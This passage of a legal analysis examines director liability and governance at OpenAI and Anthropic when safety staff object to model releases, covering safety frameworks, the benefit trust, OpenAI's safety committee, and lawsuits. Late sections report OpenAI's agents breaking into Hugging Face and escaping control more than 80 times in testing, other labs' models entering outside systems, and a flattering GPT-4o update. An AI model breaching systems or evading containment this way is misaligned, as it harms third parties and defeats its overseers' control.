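OpenAI's two frameworks offer some support for this prediction. The binding Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to less than the older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain identifies these differences:

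| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches "critical" capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Has no such assigned responsibility |
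| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The commitment to stop development shows why a company might want to keep a promise out of a binding document. When OpenAI slowed Astra's development because the model might have "critical" hacking abilities, the Preparedness Framework did not yet describe safeguards for models at that level. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, 2026, before adding them. If the commitment had been part of the Frontier Governance Framework, California's attorney general could have investigated whether restarting the run broke the law.

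The comparison comes from critics of OpenAI, and it does not show that fear of liability caused the differences. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, so a document written to satisfy it could be narrower for that reason alone. Companies also weakened their promises before any law made them enforceable. OpenAI first allowed itself to relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development in February 2026, after the act took effect, but it mainly blamed competitors who would not pause.

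OpenAI also kept its voluntary framework and acted on it when it slowed Astra. The evidence therefore fits the narrower claim that a company will put its more demanding promises in a separate document that the law does not enforce. Even that separation may be incomplete, because the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the older, voluntary framework's rules for decisions about particular models, and a plaintiff could argue that OpenAI has made those rules binding too. SB 53 also limits how far a company can narrow its binding framework, which must address every subject the act lists, including the risks of internal use.

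A safety team at a company with both a voluntary framework and a binding one should check which one its objection relies on. If the release would breach only the voluntary framework, directors who ignore the team's memo can still use the defense from version C. If it would breach the binding one, the memo should name the provision, because directors who have read this will find it hard to say later that they thought the release was legal.

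## Directors of public benefit corporations

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and none of the boards in the cases so far belonged to one. Directors of public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC must weigh the public's interests as well as profit, but for the most part this duty does not make it riskier for them to release a model over their safety team's objection.

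### The balance directors must strike

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter leaves ordinary corporate law in force except where it adds or changes a rule. It mainly adds a requirement that the board balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

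The statute does not rank the three interests or limit how much of one a board may give up for another. Anthropic's charter gives its directors no specific instructions either, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026). OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission in matters of safety and security.

The law treats a director who strikes this balance as having met her fiduciary duties if her decision was informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is strong protection, close to the business judgment rule. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested, so a founder with billions of dollars in shares can usually vote on a launch that would raise their price.

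A further rule protects directors who fail to strike the balance at all. Unless they had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for exculpation purposes, so they owe no damages for it if the charter has the usual exculpation clause.

Directors do not owe a duty to members of the public merely because the charter promises them a benefit or the company's conduct affects them. Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but someone injured by an Anthropic model could not sue the directors for neglecting that purpose, and neither could a safety researcher who owned no stock.

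### Who can enforce the balance

Stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if together they own at least 2 percent of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares are listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

Before Anthropic went public, the 2 percent rule kept almost everyone from suing. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), so plaintiffs would have needed to own about $19.3 billion in stock. Each of the seven co-founders appeared to own slightly less than 2 percent, according to Fried and Reiter, so even a co-founder could not have sued alone.

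Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, and the Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Two percent of that is $35 billion, but the $2 million alternative now applies. At the offer price of $83 a share, the calculation is:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

The number of shares required changes with the share price. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives a closing price of $88.91 on November 20, at which about 22,500 shares would be enough. A pension fund could easily own that many, and so could a group of employees who pooled their shares. Safety staff who had objected to a release might therefore be able to sue over it as stockholders, if they also met the ordinary requirements for a derivative suit.

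The threshold applies only to suits that enforce the balancing requirement. An oversight claim like the one against Blue Bell's directors rests on ordinary fiduciary duties, so a stockholder with a few shares could probably still bring one.

Plaintiffs may find some evidence in the report that every public benefit corporation must give its stockholders at least once every two years. The report sets out the board's public benefit objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and the facts on how well the company has done. If a company reported that its board considers safety staff's views before each release, but the minutes showed that it never had, stockholders could cite the discrepancy as evidence. But the statute does not require the report to cover any particular release.

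### What the form changes when safety staff object

Suppose the company in the hypothetical case is a public benefit corporation. Its directors read the safety team's memo and postpone the launch by three months, which costs $1 billion in sales. Directors of a conventional corporation could defend the same decision only by connecting it to the stockholders' interests, for example by pointing to the lawsuits and lost customers that an attack would bring. They could usually make that connection, because a model dangerous enough to worry a safety team tends to put the company at risk too.

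The directors of a public benefit corporation can defend delaying a model's release on the ground that the delay protected people the model might have hurt, even if the company would never have had to pay for the harm. This defense matters most when nobody could trace the harm to the model, or when a competitor already sells something similar and a delay mainly loses the company customers.

It is less clear whether the public benefit form also makes a release harder to defend. The best argument that it does is based on version C, in which the directors never discussed the memo. Directors of a conventional corporation could reply that they had no known duty to act on it, but the statute requires a public benefit corporation's board to balance the three interests. Directors who never discussed the memo cannot have weighed the interests of the people it was about, so stockholders could call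 their inaction bad faith.

The rule on failures to balance probably defeats this argument. Its text refers to any failure to meet the requirement, which weakens the possible reply that it covers directors who balance badly but not those who refuse to try. Stockholders would have a stronger case if they could show a conflict of interest, such as a director whose own firm was waiting to sell a product built on the model. A company that wanted to hold its directors to a stricter standard could state in its charter that a failure to balance is a breach of loyalty.

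The form may still help stockholders a little in an oversight claim, because they could cite the charter as evidence that model safety is mission-critical. Directors can hardly call safety a side issue at a company whose stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly. Directors in version B should also make sure their minutes show that they considered people outside the company as well as its legal exposure.

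Public benefit corporation status makes no difference in versions A and D. In version A, the board still needs a reporting system. In version D, the release is unlawful, and even a sincere belief that it would benefit humanity does not excuse the directors.

The public benefit corporation form makes delaying a release easier to defend, while going ahead with one remains about as easy to defend as before. Fried and Reiter cite Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, who doubt that the form can move directors away from maximizing stockholder value. How directors use their discretion may depend more on who can appoint and remove them than on the corporate form.

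### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, divides its stock into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
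|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

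The trust's power grew in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors. It was to elect three by May 2027 or once Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first, and Anthropic raised the money well before that date. The board later expanded to seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. In April 2026, Fried and Reiter counted four trust-elected directors, including Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust appointed that month.

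The trust soon lost its majority on the board. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. If the trust's directors had voted to hold back a model and the others had voted to release it, Amodei could have decided in favor of release.

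The trustees choose their own successors, for one-year terms, after consulting Anthropic. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat had been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reported. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, but none of the four in October came from that field. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

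Anthropic argues that trustees without a financial interest can balance the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. Their independence could help a safety team because directors elected by the trust can delay a profitable launch on the team's advice without fearing that investors will vote them out. The trust can also replace directors who ignore serious warnings, and it does not need to prove bad faith in court to do so. The directors in version C might therefore be replaced even if they won a lawsuit.

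Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

The trust has no direct way to stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions, but the trust would mostly have to do so through the directors it elects. The charter does require Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

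Trustees who opposed a planned release would therefore have to persuade the directors or replace them, and ten days is very little time to do either. The directors they elect also owe their fiduciary duties to Anthropic and its stockholders and do not have to follow the trustees' wishes.

### The power to change or end the trust

Stockholders can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by three of the trust's legal advisers, calls this power "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The advisers explain that the required majority grows over time because the company will need a firmer commitment as its technology becomes more powerful.

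Critics argue that a trustee who knows investors can remove her may hesitate to act when a delay would cost investors the most, which is also when a safety team is most likely to need her support. Before the public offering, outsiders could not judge how serious this weakness was, because Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the required majority. After finding no such power in the charter, loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement and urged Anthropic to publish the agreement.

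Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and think it has real advantages. They describe people like the trustees as "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override investors for the sake of a mission and answer only to themselves. The usual worry is that such guardians will give in to financial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, and hurt both the investors and the mission.

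Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that a board controlled by independent directors would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. For about twenty years, the directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its agreement with its Israeli licensee. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The next year Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, so the directors brought about the outcome they were trying to prevent. Fried and Reiter's other example is the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Altman in 2023.

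Fried and Reiter argue that the prospect of removal discourages trustees from acting unreasonably. It should deter them less in a real emergency, because most investors would not oppose the trustees if humanity were in danger, and any who did might fear public criticism or government intervention. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. If they are right, a trust with removable trustees may be the strongest version most companies would accept. They acknowledge that removable trustees have less power to pursue the mission and are more likely to do too little.

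Two failures are not much evidence, though, and a dispute over a boycott differs from a safety objection. Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors disagreed about publicly reported facts. A safety team's test results are often confidential, so investors might see only a late product and a falling share price, and conclude that the trustees were unreasonable. Fried and Reiter's reassurance is strongest when the danger is obvious. It is weaker for a disputed test like the one in version B, where the company's experts disagreed. A single delay would probably not lead investors to organize a vote against the trust, but a series of expensive delays might.

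Their paper also predates the co-founders' special share, which has changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that the founders and employees together can do so. This gives public investors less reason to think they could remove trustees who went too far, and it makes the trust's power depend partly on the people it is supposed to check. If a safety team objected to a release that Dario Amodei wanted, and the trust took the team's side, he and the other founders could try to overrule it.

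They would need the employees' support, and employees who share the fears that Axios reported in November might refuse to weaken the trust during a dispute over safety. But many employees own stock that a long delay could devalue, and Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that expects employees paid in equity to care more about profit than about the mission.

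## Nonprofit control and OpenAI's safety committee

Anthropic's trustees can influence a release only through the directors they elect. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, also chooses the directors of the business it controls, but the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release directly. The committee's members are directors of a charity, so they owe their duties to its mission. A state attorney general is the person most likely to enforce those duties.

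### What directors of a charity owe

A charity's directors owe the usual duties of care and loyalty to the charity and the purpose in its charter. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court judged the directors by corporate law rather than the stricter rules for trustees, so the business judgment rule can protect charity directors too. The court added that people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets.

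Nonprofit control changes which reasons for a release are consistent with the directors' duty of loyalty. Suppose a safety team thinks a model is dangerous, and the directors release it because investors want the revenue. Serving investors is a proper aim for directors of a conventional corporation, but directors of a charity who acted for that reason would have put investors' interests ahead of the charity's purpose.

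A charity has no stockholders to sue over such a breach, so suing falls mainly to the attorney general, who represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), from the Delaware Department of Justice, identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, even those incorporated elsewhere. California's nonprofit statute lets a few other people sue a charity's directors, including a fellow director, an officer and anyone the attorney general authorizes. A safety researcher or a member of the public ordinarily cannot sue, but either can complain to the attorney general.

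Attorneys general are elected officials with many other responsibilities, so a breach that would quickly lead to a stockholder suit at a listed company might lead to no suit at a charity.

### Personal liability at the Lemington Home

If a charity goes bankrupt, its creditors may be able to sue its directors on its behalf. The Lemington Home for the Aged, a nonprofit nursing home in Pittsburgh, filed for bankruptcy in 2005 after its directors had received years of warnings. An outside review in 2001 recommended replacing the administrator, Mel Lee Causey. The board obtained grant money to hire a successor but kept Causey. State inspectors repeatedly cited the home for poor care. Causey later worked only part time, although the state required a full-time administrator. The chief financial officer, James Shealey, stopped keeping proper accounts.

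A committee of creditors sued, and a jury held fifteen directors and officers jointly liable for $2.25 million. The jury also awarded punitive damages of $350,000 against each of five directors, $1 million against Shealey and $750,000 against Causey. In *In re Lemington Home for the Aged* (2015), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied Pennsylvania law and upheld the verdict except for the five directors' punitive damages. The court found enough evidence that the directors had known of the mismanagement and left both officers in place, but not that their conduct was outrageous enough to justify punitive damages.

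The Lemington directors behaved much like those in version C of the hypothetical case, who read the safety team's memo and do nothing. But the jury found that the Lemington directors had breached the duty of care. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware lets charities, like businesses, adopt exculpation, so a plaintiff who proved only carelessness would probably recover nothing from directors with that protection. Lemington's creditors could sue only because the home was bankrupt, and the Foundation is unlikely to face such plaintiffs soon, since its stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $200 billion in September 2026.

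### The board that fired Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this because the nonprofit controlled the whole business and investors had no vote on its board.

The directors did not publicly accuse Altman of releasing a dangerous model. But Tasha McCauley, one of the four, later testified that he had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. The lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news outlet, Schizer replied that a board cannot accept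 such conduct and may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors pressed for his return. A planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was also in doubt. Altman came back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

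No court had found that the directors exceeded their powers or breached a duty. They could lawfully fire the chief executive, but they could not make the staff keep working for a company without him. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could face the same problem if it blocked a product that employees and investors badly wanted.

Halting one model is a much smaller step than firing a chief executive, though, and the staff may support the committee. Axios reported that by November 2026 many OpenAI employees doubted the company could safely release its strongest models. The committee probably has more freedom to act than the board had in 2023, at least for delays of weeks rather than years.

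### The agreements with California and Delaware

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) run the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have lost control of safety decisions. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) defended its restructuring as a way to pursue its mission despite "intense competition from for-profit companies". According to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, OpenAI also wrote in the letter that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role.

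Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, negotiated changes and agreed in October 2025 not to object to a plan that left the nonprofit in control. The California Department of Justice (2025) and OpenAI set out the terms in a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware obtained nearly the same commitments.

The company's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, where they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors of most public benefit corporations, by contrast, have to balance the public benefit against profit. If waiting for more safety tests would cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales, its directors would have to leave that loss out of their decision.

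The clause rules out profit for stockholders as a goal, but directors may still be able to consider profit as a means to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely argue that sales pay for safety research, or that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors. If directors relied on such an argument, a court would probably ask whether they believed it at the time or thought of it after being sued.

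The clause could still hurt the directors in version C, whose best defense was that they had no known duty to act on the memo. OpenAI's directors have a known duty to judge safety issues by the mission, and a director who ignored such a memo to protect revenue would be disregarding that duty. The Delaware rule that a failure to balance interests is not bad faith might not protect them, because this clause forbids that balancing. No court has ruled on this.

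Under the memorandum, the company and the nonprofit must also sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published this contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company needs the committee's consent for each release or can go ahead unless the committee objects.

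The committee can require safeguards and halt a release even when the risk thresholds would permit it. This power matters when a model passes every formal test but still worries the people who tested it, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update. It also means that members who received a serious objection could not claim that the framework required them to allow the release.

The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives all the information its directors regularly get, plus any additional safety information they receive. Zico Kolter, the chair, should therefore see any memo that reaches the company's board, but he isn't guaranteed to see one that goes no further than the chief executive.

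Several other commitments support the committee's powers:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The company's directors | The nonprofit appoints them all and can remove them | Other stockholders can also remove up to a third of them in a year, by a two-thirds vote |
| Separate directors | Within a year, a second nonprofit director who is not on the company's board | All the others may sit on both boards |
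| Independence | Most of the company's directors must be independent | The company's own board decides who is |
| Staff and research | The company supplies what the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements | The contract is not public |
| Contact with California | Regular meetings, and advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority | The meetings are private |

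Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the limit on removals. It calls the restructuring a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit controlled the company's management, not just its safety decisions. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the nonprofit "remains in control" under the new arrangement.

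Not For Private Gain also pointed out that the nonprofit will receive more shares if OpenAI's value grows at least tenfold within fifteen years. This gives the charity a financial reason to prefer speed, which its directors would have to ignore in a safety decision unless they could honestly say that a richer charity would serve humanity better.

The agreements give an attorney general two ways to act if the SSC allows a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. An attorney general can sue the nonprofit's directors under charity law for betraying its purpose. California can also enforce the memorandum in San Francisco's Superior Court, which may be easier when OpenAI has broken a specific promise, such as its promise to appoint the second separate director.

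### How the committee has worked

Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they were willing to accept. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not disclosed which models it delayed or why.

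In the autumn of 2026, nine of the nonprofit board's eleven members also sat on the company's board, according to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*. Delaware law does not relax a director's duties because she serves on two boards. The overlap should do little legal harm on safety questions, since directors on either board may consider only the mission. The difficulty is deciding which questions are about safety. If a launch date counts as a commercial matter, the company's directors may also consider profit, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it separates safety questions from commercial ones.

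Some of the directors also have business interests in OpenAI's success. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, Not For Private Gain reported. The *Report Card* lists Altman and Adam D'Angelo, an original SSC member in 2024, among the shareholders of Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups skeptical of the company, asked Bonta to investigate that contract, as Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. If a director voted for an unsafe release, these interests would give a plaintiff a reason to question whether that director was thinking only of the mission, though they do not prove that anyone cast such a vote.

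On September 9, 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. He also joined the SSC and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded the Alignment Research Center, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

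The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. The *Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum, made about six weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over the Hugging Face incident. Both could be right, since a company under pressure can still choose a demanding critic.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it enough. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular. With Christiano, the committee now has a member who can question a safety team's test results in detail. His expertise would also count against him if he ignored a clear memo,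 because a court could infer that he understood it, as a court did with the experienced directors of the drug company Clovis.

Kolter and the other committee members still depend on other people's work. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, even though its members are part-time directors and the memorandum entitles the nonprofit to use the company's personnel. Taylor testified in Musk's case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from Kolter's testimony that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. The committee can consult these experts, but they work for the executives whose decisions it reviews. Two or three analysts who answered to Kolter could read the raw test results and check whether a summary had left out an objection.

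Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former members of the safety staff, wrote to the committee in October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts, and that nobody now knew what was permitted. They denied being the source of a press leak and acknowledged that several versions of events were circulating.

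Their letter could matter legally even if it is wrong about the dismissals. In it, they told the SSC's members that employees might be keeping safety concerns to themselves. Like the fears that Axios reported, the letter is probably too general to be a red flag. But if a safety team later stayed silent about a dangerous release, the members could not easily claim that they had no reason to check whether objections were still reaching them. An easy response would be to ask Kolter or Christiano to meet safety staff without their managers.

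### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated to it, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and others had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit's work into a profitable business and had unjustly enriched themselves. OpenAI's lawyers argued, among other things, that he had waited too long and had tried to hire its employees for a rival business.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Elon Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). The jurors stopped at the first question on their verdict form, so they never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explained. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged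 breach. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* reported. Musk said he would appeal.

The outcome therefore settled very little about who may enforce a charitable mission. Because the judge let a donor's claim go to trial, donors have some basis for arguing that they can sue. But the verdict gives them no precedent for winning, and it does not show that OpenAI kept its promises. In practice, a donor who thinks a charity is drifting from its purpose has to sue within a few years of when they should have noticed, and that moment is hard to identify when the change is gradual.

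The case also did not help safety staff. Musk based his claims on his donations, and few employees could do the same. He had also brought California Attorney General Bonta into the suit, but Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). An attorney general can decide whether and when to enforce a charity's purpose, and a private plaintiff cannot easily force him to take part.

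The trial in Musk's lawsuit made public Kolter's testimony about the two delays and Taylor's description of the nonprofit. An attorney general can use both as evidence.

### California investigates OpenAI

The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced that the state had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritize safety. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the department's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

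California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It accuses them of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about how closely OpenAI supervised its tests. Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also complained that the company had told his investigators about 80 incidents without giving them the details they requested, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026).

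OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company takes such behavior seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside systems during tests that year, which supports his claim that the problem is common but does not address the allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored its own warnings.

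Bonta brought the suit under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He did not sue for breach of a charity director's duties, and he named no individual director as a defendant. He had good reason to choose these laws, because they do not require him to prove what any director was thinking and they let him ask the court to order safer testing. A suit against the SSC's members would require evidence of what they knew before July, which was still not public in September.

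Naming the Foundation as a defendant could hurt the public Bonta wants to protect, because the public is the charity's beneficiary and any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of money meant for charity. An action under charity law could instead ask a court to remove the directors or make them repay the charity's losses.

The evidence in the case could lead to such an action. If OpenAI told the SSC about dozens of containment failures and the committee did nothing, its members would look like the directors in version C. If nobody had told them and they had never asked for such reports, they would look more like the Boeing board before the first crash.

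## Stockholder suits: what must be proved and who pays

Stockholders can bring a derivative suit without waiting for an attorney general to act. In such a suit, a stockholder sues the directors on the corporation's behalf, and any recovery goes to the corporation. The plaintiff has to get past several obstacles before she can question a witness, and she usually starts without the safety team's memo, the most important document.

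### Owning the stock

Delaware requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the directors' alleged misconduct and to keep it until the case ends. A single share is enough for an ordinary oversight claim, even at a public benefit corporation.

The timing of share ownership causes more trouble than the amount. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so someone who first bought them then could not sue over a model that Anthropic released in September, but an employee who already held shares in September could. An employee who held only unexercised options probably could not, because an option holder is not yet a stockholder.

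A safety team employee would already know about the objection, but she could not simply give the memo to a law firm. She probably owes the company a duty of confidentiality, and SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general and certain others but not to stockholders' lawyers. Her knowledge would still help her request the right records from the company.

### Demanding the company's records

Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets a stockholder inspect certain company records for a purpose related to her interest as a stockholder, such as investigating whether directors broke their duties. She must make the demand in writing and under oath, and explain which records she wants and why. If the company refuses or does not answer within five business days, she can go to the Court of Chancery. FloSports stockholders who made three demands lost in the Delaware Supreme Court because they had not followed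 this procedure, according to the law firm McCarter & English.

The stockholder also needs a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing. This takes some evidence, but much less than she would need to win the suit. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court held, three to two, that news reports with anonymous sources can provide that basis if they are reliable enough. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Rules in Section 220* (2026) explains that Rhode Island's public pension system had relied on such reports to demand records about the sale of Paramount. The court also allowed judges, in exceptional circumstances, to consider evidence that appears after the demand.

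That ruling could matter a lot at AI companies, where outsiders often learn of safety disputes from unnamed employees. A news story would probably be enough if it reported that the company released a named model over the safety team's written objection and in breach of the company's framework, but a story about general anxiety among the staff might not be.

The harder question is which records she can then see. Delaware courts used to be able to order a company to produce emails if its formal board papers were not enough, as Mondaq (2025) describes. Even then, emails were "the exception and not the rule", in the words of Morris James (2026), a Delaware law firm. The state narrowed access further in March 2025 with a law known as SB 21, which limits most inspections to nine kinds of records. Three of them would be especially useful in a suit over a release:

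- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action the board or a committee took;
- materials that the board or a committee received "in connection with actions taken";
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers.

The words "in connection with actions taken" could make a large difference in the hypothetical case. In version B, the directors read the memo and approved the release, so the memo is plainly on the list. In version C, they read it and did nothing, so the company could argue that the board took no action for the memo to be connected with. A court might well reject this argument because accepting it would reward directors for ignoring their papers.

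In version A the memo never reached the board, so it is not on the list. The stockholder might still have a good case with the minutes alone. If three years of minutes contain nothing about model safety, she has the same kind of evidence that Marchand used against Blue Bell's directors.

To get anything beyond the list, she must show a compelling need for specific records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are "necessary and essential" to her purpose. Wright (2025), a magistrate of the Court of Chancery, issued the first ruling on the amended statute in *Moran v. Unation, Inc.* According to the law firm Reed Smith, his test for a compelling need requires that the records be pivotal to the stockholder's purpose and that she be unable to get the information from the listed records or another source. A plaintiff in version A could argue that the memo meets this test, but she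 would have to prove it without having read the memo. A detailed press account or a former employee's sworn statement might be enough.

Robert Moran, a former chief executive of the events company Unation, obtained nearly everything he asked for, including some records beyond the list. But Unation never sent a lawyer to court, so Wright took Moran's allegations as true. In *Mu v. GenScript Corporation* (2026), where the company did contest the demand, the Delaware Court of Chancery held a trial and refused a stockholder's request for bank statements, invoices and other records beyond the list. The magistrate, Selena Molina, also held that the stockholder had undercut his demand by filing his main lawsuit before he had the records. A plaintiff should therefore finish the records demand before filing the main lawsuit.

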